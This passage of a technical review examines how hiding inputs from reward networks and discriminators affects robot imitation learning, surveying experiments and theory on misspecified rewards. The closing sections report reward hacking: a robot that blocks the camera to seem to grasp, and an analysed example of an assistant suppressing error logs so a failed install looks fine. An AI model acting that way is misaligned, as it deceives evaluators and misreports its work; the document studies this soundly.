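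However, the policy kept its joint readings and gained the discriminator's new inputs and a sensor for whether the body is upright. Both networks also lost every feature measured relative to the surroundings rather than the body. These changes could explain part of the improvement. Merel and colleagues could check the arm imitators, but not the humanoid ones, against the task reward that had trained the demonstrator.

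### Separate inputs for actor, critic and discriminator

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors, split the reward into two parts as well as giving the networks different inputs. Their simulated characters had to do things like dribble a ball to a target while moving like the people or animals in a set of motion clips. The reward was

$$r = 0.5\,r^G + 0.5\,r^S,$$

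where $r^G$ is a hand-written task reward and $r^S$ is a *style reward* from a discriminator. The discriminator received the velocity and rotation of the pelvis, the joint rotations and velocities, and the positions of the hands and feet, at two successive time steps. The policy also received the goal and, depending on the task, the state of the ball or the height of the ground ahead.

This is roughly the opposite of the mask that Zhu and colleagues used for block stacking, which kept the objects and hid the arm. The masks differ because a style reward measures whether the body moves naturally, so its relevant features are the body's joints, not the ball. Leaving out the ball also made it possible to use clips recorded without one for dribbling, and to reuse the same clips for several tasks.

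Peng and colleagues kept the joint readings that Merel and colleagues had removed, but still described the resulting motions as nearly indistinguishable from recordings of human actors. Among other changes to the discriminator's training, they added a penalty on how sharply its output changes around the recorded data, which they found crucial. Joint readings therefore don't always lead to jerky movement, and the problem in the earlier humanoid experiment may have come partly from how the discriminator was trained.

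Three humanoid controllers from 2025 and 2026 use the style reward from *AMP*. Papers on such controllers often call the policy the *actor*. Training also involves a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The robot needs neither the critic nor the discriminator after training, so both can use information that only a simulator provides.

Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillX*, trained a humanoid to trap, dribble and shoot a soccer ball, with a separate discriminator for each skill. They list the inputs at each time step:

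| Input | Numbers | Actor | Critic | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and velocities | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Trunk's rotation speed | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Direction of gravity, previous action | 28 | yes | yes | no |
| Ball position, target position, skill command | 7 | yes | yes | no |
| Trunk's linear velocity, foot contacts | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Ball velocity | 3 | no | yes | no |
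| Positions of 26 body parts | 78 | no | no | yes |
| Total | | 88 | 96 | 136 |

Masking doesn't have to make the discriminator's input smaller than the actor's. Here the actor receives 440 numbers covering the last five time steps, but the discriminator receives more numbers per step. The mask removes the ball, the target and the command from the discriminator's input, while the simulator adds measurements that the actor lacks.

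*Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid to walk and to get up after a fall. Its discriminator receives only the positions of 20 joints over a window of five steps, while the policy receives 69 numbers per step and a ten-step history. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains humanoids to box. Its discriminator receives joint rotations, joint velocities and the trunk's rotation speed, while the policy also receives the positions of the opponent's torso and fists.

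A style reward can help with the task even though its discriminator receives no information about the task. Ye and colleagues trained two policies with the same network design, one with task rewards only and one with a single *AMP* discriminator added. In 100 simulated trials per skill, the discriminator raised the success rate from 9% to 87% for shooting and from 5% to 94% for dribbling. In the boxing experiments, leaving out the style reward lowered the share of punches that landed from 68.5% to 49.0%. These comparisons show the value of adding a discriminator, but isolating the value of the mask would require a second discriminator that also received information about the ball or the opponent.

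### Constraining what the discriminator does not receive

The learned reward doesn't constrain the masked dimensions, so designers often add reward terms that do. A discriminator that receives only joint positions can't directly detect leaning, foot slip or motor strain. For walking, Zhao and colleagues use 21 hand-written terms in addition to the style reward, including penalties for tilt, foot slip, torque and collisions. Designers also write similar penalties for walking robots trained without a discriminator, so the mask is not the only reason for them.

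Once there are several terms, the policy can trade one against another. In *AMP*, the discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the policy's motion, and the style reward is

$$r^S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(D-1)^2\big].$$

When the discriminator can't tell the two apart, $D = 0$ and the style reward is 0.75. If the task and style rewards have equal weights, the policy does better by abandoning natural movement altogether when this raises the task reward by more than 0.75 per step. The designer has to choose weights so that this trade lowers the total reward.

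Merel and colleagues ran into a related problem when they taught their humanoid to get up from the ground. They added a small reward for having the head at standing height, but in some training runs the humanoid repeatedly got up and fell over. This was probably because the clips showed people getting up, so repeating the movement matched the demonstrations better than standing still, and the height reward was too small to outweigh this.

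The policy can also exploit the added reward terms, and a mask on the discriminator does not prevent this because they are separate terms in the sum. Yin and colleagues warn that in humanoid boxing, a simple reward for contact often leads to pushing, leaning and passive collisions instead of punches. Their reward for a hit therefore requires contact at the boxer's wrist, contact at the opponent's torso, and a fist that moves towards the opponent faster than the boxer's own torso does. Walking into the opponent with still arms earns no reward from this term.

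### When the reward depends on something the policy cannot observe

Giving the discriminator information that the policy lacks can make the reward hard to learn from. Suppose the discriminator rewards a steady walking pace, but the policy doesn't receive the robot's speed. If the robot is too fast as often as it is too slow, speeding up and slowing down are each right half the time. Both actions earn the same reward on average, so training favours neither. In general, the policy can only maximise $\mathbb{E}[r \mid o, a]$, the reward averaged over everything its observation leaves open, and the best action for that average may be a poor one in each particular case.

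This was less of a problem for Zhu and colleagues, because their policy could mostly work out the block positions from its camera image.

A critic can improve training by using a variable hidden from the policy. Training reinforces an action according to how far the reward that followed exceeded the critic's estimate. If the robot's speed adds to the reward whatever the policy does, a critic that receives the speed can include that part in its estimate. Subtracting the estimate then leaves a clearer signal about the action. But the policy still can't use the speed to choose whether to speed up or slow down, because it would need to receive the speed when it acts.

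Past observations can supply some of the missing information, since changes in position over time reveal velocity. Ye and colleagues trained part of their actor to predict the velocities of the robot and the ball from the last five steps, using the simulator's exact values as targets. In their hardest test, the simulated robot had to trap a ball, dribble it through three points and shoot. The complete system succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% without the ball-velocity prediction and 15.8% without either prediction. Having the history was not enough, since a policy that received the same five steps with no special processing succeeded 20.0% of the time.

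These results are only indirect evidence about the reward, because controlling a ball requires knowing its velocity regardless of what the discriminator receives. The drop to 15.8% also partly reflects the particular network, since a simpler one that made no velocity predictions reached 32.6%.

Another approach does not learn directly from the reward at first. Zhao and colleagues begin with two teacher policies that receive facts such as the ground's friction and the robot's exact mass. They then train a student policy to reproduce the teachers' actions from proprioception alone. The student gets a target action at each step, which is easier to learn from than a noisy reward. But where the right action depends on friction that the student can't infer, it will tend towards a compromise between the actions suited to different levels of friction, like the two-link arm that can't tell its poses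 apart.

### Policies that learn from the wrong inputs

Extra inputs can harm a policy too. In *behavioural cloning*, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from recorded data by minimising $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$, with no reward and no trial and error. It may come to rely on a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them, a failure called *causal confusion*. Park, Seo and colleagues, in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with the Atari game Pong, which displays the score on the screen. They trained policies on images with the score shown or covered, and tested them on both. A game of Pong can end anywhere from −21 to 21, and the results are averages over four runs:

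| Training images | Tested with score shown | Tested with score covered |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Score covered | 15.9 | 16.6 |

In this case, hiding the score from the policy during training made it play much better, even when the score was visible again in the test.

In behavioural cloning, relying on the score lowers the error on the recorded games, and training doesn't show that this fails when the policy plays for itself. By contrast, a policy trained by reinforcement learning plays throughout training. If it moves the paddle according to the score, it misses the ball and loses reward, so training discourages the habit. This correction depends on the reward being right. Spurious features in the reward network are therefore a more serious problem, because the policy's own experience can't correct them.

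The correction also covers only situations that come up in training. If the lamp over the robot's table always has the same brightness, a policy may come to depend on it and fail in a brighter room. Designers usually deal with this by varying the training conditions, so that the policy can keep all its inputs and learn which ones stay reliable. Ye and colleagues, for example, varied the ball's mass, friction and bounce.

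Park and colleagues' remedy for behavioural cloning also hides parts of the image only during training, and the policy receives the whole image in use. A separate network first sorts the parts of each image into groups that look alike, which roughly correspond to objects. Training then hides each group at random half the time, so the policy can't depend too heavily on any single object, and nobody has to say which objects are spurious. Park and colleagues tested this on 27 Atari games, with the previous action printed on the screen as a misleading clue. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play, the mean score rose from 73.2% to 105.6%, and the median from 44.1% to 51.2%.

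One of their results may count against the argument that practice corrects a policy. On six of the games they also tried GAIL, whose policy learns by playing, and in most of them it did worse than their version of behavioural cloning. But GAIL's discriminator, which supplies the reward, was itself trained on games with the misleading clue on the screen, so the comparison can't show whether GAIL did worse because of its discriminator or because practice failed to correct its policy.

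## Does a masked discriminator give faster training and better policies?

In the most direct test so far, a simulated arm learned to stack blocks with a masked discriminator but only to lift them with an unmasked one. Papers often describe such results as gains in efficiency, which can mean three different things. The policy might reach a given level of performance in fewer *environment steps* (less practice in the simulator), the designer might need to record fewer demonstrations, or the *final return* (the total reward per episode at the end of training) might be higher. One gain doesn't imply the others, since a policy can learn quickly but stall at a mediocre level, and one that needs few demonstrations may still need millions of steps of practice.

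### Six tasks with one robot arm

Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers on six tasks. A person demonstrated each task 30 times with a 3D motion controller, which took less than half an hour per task. The discriminator received a different set of object-centric features for each task:

| Task | Steps per episode | Discriminator's input |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100 | Block relative to gripper |
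| Stack one block on another | 500 | Each block relative to gripper |
| Clear two blocks off the table | 1,000 | Each block relative to gripper, positions of both blocks |
| Clear a toy car and a box off the table | 500 | Car and box relative to gripper, positions of both |
| Pour "liquid" (small spheres) from a mug | 500 | Position of mug, mug relative to gripper and to the other container |
| Sort toy planes and cars into boxes | 1,000 | Nearest plane and nearest car relative to gripper |

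The policy received a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and 24 numbers describing the arm's joints and fingers. The critic received the physical state from the simulator, including the positions and velocities of the arm and the objects.

The reward was a mixture of imitation and task success,

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{GAIL}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{task}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The task reward depends only on which stage the arm has reached. In block stacking, each step earns 0.125 once the gripper has reached the orange block, 0.25 while the block is lifted, and 1 while it rests on the pink block. Some training episodes began partway through the task, in a state copied from a demonstration, so that the policy could practise the later stages early on.

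This system solved all six tasks with occasional failures. Averaged over five runs, it clearly outperformed both reinforcement learning alone ($\lambda = 0$) and GAIL alone ($\lambda = 1$) on every task except lifting, where reinforcement learning alone did about as well. The GAIL-only version had the same masked discriminator, so these comparisons don't test the mask. They show that a masked discriminator isn't enough by itself, since GAIL alone beat reinforcement learning alone only at pouring.

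In the task of clearing two blocks off the table, reinforcement learning alone improved faster, but the full system ended with a higher return after finding a strategy that the human operators hadn't used.

### What happened without the mask

Zhu and colleagues tested the mask with an *ablation* on the block-stacking task, changing one component of the system at a time. One group of the resulting policies learned to stack and reached average returns above 400, while the other learned only to lift and reached 200 to 300.

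Giving the discriminator the full arm state put the policy in the worse group. Training the critic on images instead of physical states, or using only one of the two rewards, had the same effect. Giving the discriminator the policy's actions made little difference. The policy also still learned to stack without its memory of earlier steps, or without the extra training task of predicting object positions.

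The relative size of the rewards may explain why the unmasked policy stopped at lifting. With $\lambda = 0.5$, moving from a lifted block to a stacked one adds 0.375 to the reward per step. In the earlier worked example, an unmasked discriminator late in training gave 1.10 for holding the demonstrator's typical pose, or 0.55 after weighting. If the real discriminator rewarded the pose about as strongly, copying it would have added more reward than finishing the stack. This is only a guess based on invented numbers, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure which arm movements the unmasked discriminator rewarded.

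The result for actions is a little surprising, because the actions are joint velocities and so contain information about the arm. But as with the two-link arm, their effect on the gripper depends on the pose, so a discriminator that doesn't receive the joint angles may learn little from them.

The ablation is good evidence that the mask raised the return on this task. But it is only one ablation on one task, read from learning curves, and Zhu and colleagues don't state how many runs each curve averages. The returns are also hard to convert into success rates. Under the listed task rewards, an arm that held the orange block in the air for all 500 steps would earn 125, yet the policies that "only learn to lift" earned 200 to 300. Perhaps some of the scored episodes started with the blocks already stacked, or the plotted returns include some of the imitation reward.

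Of the three claims, the ablation mainly supports the one about higher final return. In a weak sense the mask also saved environment steps, since only the masked policy reached 400 before training ended. But the unmasked policy might have needed twice as many steps or might never have reached 400, so the saving can't be calculated. The experiment provides no evidence about the number of demonstrations needed, because every version used the same 30.

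Zhu and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that the exact choice of object-centric features mattered little as long as they carried enough information about the task. But people who knew the tasks chose all the features, and the simulator supplied exact positions, so a careless choice or a noisy position estimate might not work as well.

The real-robot results don't test the mask either, because no policy trained with an unmasked discriminator was tried on the real arm. After training in simulation, the policy lifted a block in 16 of 25 trials on the real arm (64%) and stacked blocks in 7 of 20 (35%). These rates are for the whole system, which included randomised lighting and camera positions. Lifting rose from 12 to 16 successes out of 25 after a further round of training with randomly dropped commands, which was meant to prepare the policy for delays on the real arm.

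### Later tests of final performance

Few later experiments vary only the discriminator's inputs, and most of them remove relevant features instead of irrelevant ones. The most detailed is in *ADP* (adversarial dynamics priors), where Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to keep walking after a push. The discriminator received the velocity of the body's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the force under each foot, and whether each foot was touching the ground. It also received the commanded walking velocity and the robot's current deviation from it. Each input covered a window of eight time steps.

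For comparison, they trained a policy with the style reward from *AMP*, whose discriminator received joint angles, joint velocities, and the positions of the hands and feet. They then removed individual features from their own discriminator, or changed the length of its window, while keeping the training algorithm, reward weights and reference data the same. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot stayed up after a push that suddenly changed its velocity by 3 metres per second:

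| Discriminator's input | Stayed up |
|---|---|
| All of *ADP*'s features, 8 steps | 91.4% |
| Without foot forces | 82.0% |
| Without angular momentum | 45.3% |
| Without foot-contact indicators | 30.5% |
| All features, 1 step | 28.1% |
| All features, 4 steps | 49.2% |
| All features, 16 steps | 33.6% |
| Joint features, as in *AMP* | 73.4% |

The comparison with *AMP* comes closest to testing a mask that hides the joints, and it favours hiding them. But the discriminators differed in several other ways, since *ADP*'s also received the walking command and the deviation from it. The reference joint angles were also somewhat artificial, because Lee and colleagues first computed walking trajectories for a simplified robot, modelled as a single rigid body with forces at its feet, and then worked out joint angles to fit them. Imitating these angles may be less useful than imitating recorded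 human ones, and the team notes that it didn't compare *ADP* with an *AMP* discriminator trained on high-quality human recordings.

Removing input helped in one of the window comparisons, where shortening the window from 16 steps to 8 raised the success rate from 33.6% to 91.4%. Lee and colleagues attribute the long window's failure partly to timing differences between the simplified trajectories and a robot that has to react to pushes. This fits the earlier argument that a discriminator does harm when it can detect differences that the policy cannot remove.

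But removing the contact indicators lowered the success rate by 61 percentage points, which is surprising because a foot in the air carries no force, so the foot forces should already provide most of the same information. The form in which the network receives information may matter as much as the information itself. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the table gives one figure per version and no spread across repeated training runs. Lee and colleagues also tuned the reward weights for the complete system and then kept them fixed, which may favour that system.

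In *PhysHSI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to carry boxes and sit on chairs, using a discriminator that received the object's position along with the robot's joint angles and other body measurements. Removing the object information from the reference data lowered the success rate from 79% to 55% for carrying and from 91% to 72% for sitting, averaged over five random seeds. They explain that the object's position lets the discriminator distinguish the stages of the task, so it can reward walking towards the box when the robot is far away and keeping the box between the hands during carrying. The object data also helped to set up the starting states of training episodes, so the change in the discriminator's input may not account for the whole drop.

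These results agree with Zhu and colleagues about keeping object positions, but they don't show that joint readings are harmful. Wang and colleagues kept the joint angles in the discriminator's input throughout and still got high success rates.

A discriminator can work with joint readings alone. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and trained it to put an object on a plate in simulation. The discriminator received only eight joint positions, roughly the reverse of the block-stacking mask, and compared them with those of a more capable teacher model. The success rate rose from 26.2% to 76.6% without any task reward.

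Joint positions were probably more useful here than for block stacking because the policy could already do the task about a quarter of the time, and it controlled the same kind of arm as the teacher, so it could copy the teacher's poses. But joint positions don't show where the object is. In one trial the policy put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. Counting only trials that ended with the object on the plate, success was 58.6%. The missing object position may not explain the drop, because the teacher's own success rate also fell on this stricter measure, from 93.8% to 77.3%.

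Zhu and Wang's early attempts show how easily one could credit a mask with an improvement that came from something else. When the discriminator received actions as well as states, it classified 99.8% of its inputs correctly and the policy didn't improve. After they removed the actions and made several other changes, the discriminator's accuracy fell to about 78%, but the policy still succeeded in only 26.2% of trials. Success reached 68.8% only after they raised the policy's *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to its weights, 25-fold. They never tried the higher learning rate with actions included, so we don't know whether removing the actions mattered.

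A discriminator that has learned a relevant feature doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a GAIL discriminator for a table game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball. The discriminator consistently gave higher scores when the peg was closer to the ball, which is sensible to reward, and its accuracy stayed at a moderate 55–60%, but the policy still played badly. The discriminator received only one moment of play at a time, so it had no direct information about how the ball and peg had been moving.

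### Training speed

There is good reason to expect a mask to reduce the number of environment steps needed for training. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) describes how a discriminator can become overconfident early in training, when the policy's behaviour is still far from the demonstrations, and give an uninformative reward. Removing inputs can delay this by making the policy's behaviour harder to distinguish from the demonstrations. The benefit would come at the start of training, whereas the drift towards spurious features causes harm later.

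A large ablation study could measure how much a mask speeds up training, but *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) did not test one that removes irrelevant parts of the state. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 policies on ten simulated tasks, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. The only choice of discriminator input they tested was whether to include actions alongside the state.

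Including actions in the discriminator's input helped on most tasks when the demonstrations came from another trained policy, though the discriminator did almost as well without them. With human demonstrations, including actions hurt performance on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Orsini and colleagues suspect a difference in timing was the cause. People stopped when they considered the task finished, whereas the policy's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the policy had to make similar movements at a different speed. Actions would then help the discriminator detect a difference that the policy couldn't avoid.

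Their scores combine training speed with final performance, because they tested each policy ten times during training and averaged the results. A policy that reached 60% of the demonstrator's performance by the first test and never improved would score 60. One that rose steadily from 10% to 100% would score 55, even though it ended up much better. The score is useful for choosing an algorithm, but it can't show whether an input sped up training or improved the final policy.

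The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the block-stacking ablation. Orsini and colleagues found that some design choices interact strongly, and they warn that changing one at a time can be misleading. For example, the best learning rate for a discriminator depended on how they regularised it, meaning how they kept it from fitting the training data too closely. One effective method was *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training. It worked best when it also removed half of the discriminator's inputs at random, in effect a mask that requires no knowledge of the task. Regularisation mattered most on the harder tasks and with human demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues used human demonstrations and a simple three-layer discriminator, so better regularisation might have narrowed the gap between their masked and unmasked policies.

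More direct evidence of a saving in steps comes from a learned reward that isn't a discriminator. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, trained a network on videos of people doing household tasks, such as opening a microwave. Given an image, the network predicts how points on the relevant objects will move next. The robot's reward compares this prediction with what actually happened:

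$$r_t = \sum_i \max\big(\cos\theta_{i,t},\, 0\big),$$

where $\theta_{i,t}$ is the angle between the predicted and the observed movement of point $i$. A point that moves in exactly the predicted direction adds 1, and one that moves sideways or backwards adds 0. The mask limits the sum to points on task-relevant objects, so the reward doesn't depend directly on whether a human hand or a robot gripper moves them.

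In simulation, Verghese and Atkeson compared this reward with a version that had no object mask. The unmasked reward was noisier, and the policy needed more practice to learn from it. This supports the claim about environment steps, but again only on one task. The reward network also stays fixed while the policy trains, so the experiment doesn't test whether masking prevents a discriminator from drifting. On real robots, the whole system raised success rates by more than 30% with about an hour of practice. That gain also depended on ten robot demonstrations and a policy already trained on them.

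### Number of demonstrations

None of these discriminator experiments tested whether a mask reduces the number of demonstrations needed. That would require training masked and unmasked discriminators on, say, 5, 10, 30 and 100 demonstrations and comparing the resulting policies. Zhu and colleagues always used 30 demonstrations per task, and Orsini and colleagues always used 11. Some researchers report needing fewer demonstrations with masks derived from language, but those masks don't act on a discriminator.

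Zhu and Wang's experiment shows why demonstrations and environment steps are worth counting separately. They recorded 1,280 teacher episodes once and never added more. Their best policy then trained for 76,800 episodes of its own. A competing method, in which the teacher could score the policy's actions throughout training, reached a slightly higher success rate (81.6%) after 15,360 episodes. The discriminator allowed training without further help from the teacher, but that training took five times as many episodes.

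A mask might reduce the number of demonstrations needed because a discriminator with fewer inputs has less to memorise. But the object-centric mask hides only the joint readings and keeps the block positions. With only a handful of demonstrations, a discriminator could still memorise where each block started, as Żołna and colleagues' discriminators did.

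## What happens when the mask hides too little or too much?

If the mask leaves a spurious feature in the reward network's input, the policy may exploit it. The policy earns the same reward whether or not it gets part of the task right if the mask removes the feature relevant to that part. Tien and colleagues tested both errors on preference models by changing the reward network's inputs and training policies on the resulting rewards. They ran their experiments in simulation, like most other experiments on this question.

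### Three tasks with a known true reward

The study's main results come from three tasks. In Reacher, described earlier, the arm learned to spin instead of reaching for its target. In Feeding, a robot must carry pieces of food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it must scratch a particular spot on the patient's arm.

Each simulator comes with a hand-written reward, which Tien and colleagues treated as the true one. They trained an expert policy on it, then made 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the expert's actions random to produce 324 recordings of very different quality. Pairing each recording with every other one gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons, which they labelled using the true reward. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. They measured the reward network's accuracy on a separate set of 60 recordings, which gives 1,770 pairs.

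The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Reward network's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | True return with learned reward | True return with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

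On all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher total to the bad policy than to the good one (277 against 124 in Feeding, for example). The training algorithm was therefore not at fault, since it had found a policy that the reward network scored highly.

### Leaving spurious features in

In Reacher, the true reward is

$$r = -\lVert x_{\text{tip}} - x_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

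which penalises distance from the target and large motor commands. The reward network received 13 numbers. Five of them were relevant: the vector from target to tip (three numbers) and the two motor commands. The other eight were the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joint velocities, and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues call these *distractors*.

Removing all eight distractors greatly improved the policy. When some remained, performance fell almost linearly with their number. This is probably the closest test of an object-centric mask on a preference model, since it keeps a relative position and drops the joint readings, much as Zhu and colleagues did for block stacking.

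The distractors also seem to have affected how the network treated the relevant inputs. The true reward penalises large commands, and without the distractors the network mostly did too. With them, it rewarded large commands to the second joint and an increase in one component of the vector from the target to the tip.

In Feeding, removing the distractors did not help, because the main error involved a relevant feature. Nearly all the recordings approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon forwards almost always brought it closer. The network learned to reward forward movement, when it should have rewarded being close to the mouth, whether the spoon was in front of it or behind it. The policy then moved the spoon up to the mouth and sometimes past it, behind the patient's head. No mask can fix this, because the network needs the spoon's position. Adding recordings with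 the spoon behind the head might fix it, and so might giving the network the absolute distance.

Itch Scratching was harder still. The network made the same mistake about direction and also rewarded movement of two of the arm's joints, so the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors did not produce a policy that could scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, the contact point has moved far enough since the last contact, and the force stays below a limit. The network had all the information needed to compute this rule but didn't learn it.

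Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. Similarly, foot-contact indicators helped in the walking experiment even though the discriminator already received the foot forces. Choosing which raw inputs to keep may therefore not be enough, and the designer may have to compute a new one. But a designer who can write an input that detects scratching has already written most of a reward for scratching, and so has less need to learn one.

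### Removing a relevant feature

The true reward for Feeding depends on how much food ends up in the patient's mouth and how much on the floor. Tien and colleagues withheld this information from the reward network but kept labels that depended on it:

| Reward used to train the policy | Success | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with all relevant features | 97.3% | 126.1 |
| Learned, without the food | 4.0% | −120.8 |
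| True reward, policy doesn't receive the food | 99.0% | 128.9 |

With the food missing from the reward network's input, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4.0%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper reports two different success rates for networks that had all the relevant features and doesn't reconcile them. The lower rate, 60.3% in the main experiment, is still far above 4.0%.

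The last row of the table shows that the policy didn't need to observe the food. It only had to learn a way of moving the spoon that usually keeps the food on it, and it could learn this from the true reward, which dropped whenever food fell. The reward network, however, has to distinguish a full spoon from an empty one. The policy usually needs more information than the reward network, but here it needed less. A designer therefore shouldn't choose the mask only from the policy's inputs. Since the reward network runs only during training, it could use a temporary sensor, such as an extra camera pointed at the spoon.

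A network that lacks a relevant feature has to guess it from the others. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the network learns roughly the average

$$\hat r(u) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[r^*(s) \mid \phi(s)=u\big]$$

over the training states whose kept features equal $u$. (This would be exact for a network fitted directly to reward values with squared error, and is only approximate for comparisons.) Suppose delivering food is worth 1 and 90% of the recorded spoons that reached the mouth still carried it. The network would then give 0.9 to any spoon that reaches the mouth. A policy can reach the mouth faster by moving carelessly, and it would keep getting 0.9 even if it spilled the food every time. The average was right for the recordings but not for the new policy.

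In the experiment, the network without food information put more weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and on a joint angle and two motor commands that have no bearing on the true reward. One likely reason is that recordings with many random actions had both jerky movements and spilled food, so the arm's movements helped predict which recording was better. Hiding a relevant feature can thus make a network rely more on any spurious ones that remain.

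Missing information can also change which features count as spurious. Tien and colleagues list the spoon's orientation as a distractor, which is reasonable when the network's inputs include the food's location. Without the location, a tilted spoon would be one of the better clues that the food has fallen off. The network probably received the orientation as an input and still failed, so such a clue may not be enough.

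### When the policy trades away what the reward omits

The policy may have spilled food only because it gained nothing by being careful. A policy may also have an incentive to make an omitted feature worse, if doing so frees up time, energy or another resource for the features that earn reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens.

In their model, a person's utility $U(s)$ increases in each of $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1,\dots,s_L$. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases in every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and increases in each of those.

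If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could then lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the state would not be the best one for the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. With floors of 0 and a starting point chosen for illustration, optimisation goes like this:

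| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves throughout. Utility also improves at first, because the system starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity, but ends up below its starting level.

The floor of 0 limits the damage here. A second theorem gives the conditions under which an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. For every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds exactly when, for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any $u$, however low, a sufficiently low floor on that attribute guarantees that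 full optimisation leaves utility at $u$ or below. Diminishing returns are the typical cause: as an attribute grows, each further unit of resource spent on it buys less utility, and the amount eventually approaches zero. (The proof also assumes that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resource cost of an attribute never becomes negligible.)

The theorem doesn't apply to a correct mask because the person doesn't care about the features it hides. The height of the robot's elbow, for example, doesn't matter to anyone unless the elbow hits a wall. If the quickest route to the block passes through the wall, the masked feature competes with the rewarded one. An omitted feature does little harm if it doesn't compete for resources or if its worst possible value is tolerable.

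The theorem fits preference models better than discriminators. A preference model may give more and more reward as some feature increases, whereas a discriminator rewards the policy for matching the demonstrations. With a discriminator, once the kept features occur as often as they did in the demonstrations, the policy gains nothing from sacrificing the hidden ones further, though it could still do a lot of damage before then.

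Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to require the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, which lets the designer choose a proxy that rises only when utility does. This requirement is hard to enforce without a list of the omitted attributes. The second is to change the proxy as the world changes, so that it always rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, the designer would stop or change the proxy when all four attributes reached 5. This works only if the robot makes no wasteful trades and acts slowly enough for the person to keep up. For a learned reward, the second remedy would mean rechecking the mask as the policy improves, because a feature that was safe to leave out at first may not stay safe.

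### When the evaluator's view is incomplete

In the Feeding experiment, the labels were right but the network lacked an input. Sometimes the person giving the labels lacks information. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that had to grasp objects while people judged it on video. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so the robot only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

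Changing the mask would probably not have been enough, because even with exact coordinates for the hand and the object, the reward network would have learned to predict the evaluators' judgements, including the mistaken ones.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. The policy receives the full state, as it often does with a masked reward, but the evaluator receives only an observation $O(s)$ and has to guess the rest. If $B$ describes the evaluator's beliefs about what happened and $G$ is the true return, then the reward model learns, up to a constant,

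$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big],$$

where $s$ and $s'$ now stand for whole sequences of states. This is how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator. It has the same form as the average that a network without food information learns, with the evaluator's beliefs in place of the training data.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. Suppose that skipping is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −5, and a failure with hidden errors is worth −6. The evaluator can't distinguish skipping from a hidden failure, because both leave the log empty. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely, it values an empty log at $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$. Hiding a failure therefore raises its apparent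 value from −5 to −0.6, even though it lowers the true value to −6. A successful installation looks the same with or without suppression, so the policy learns to suppress errors.

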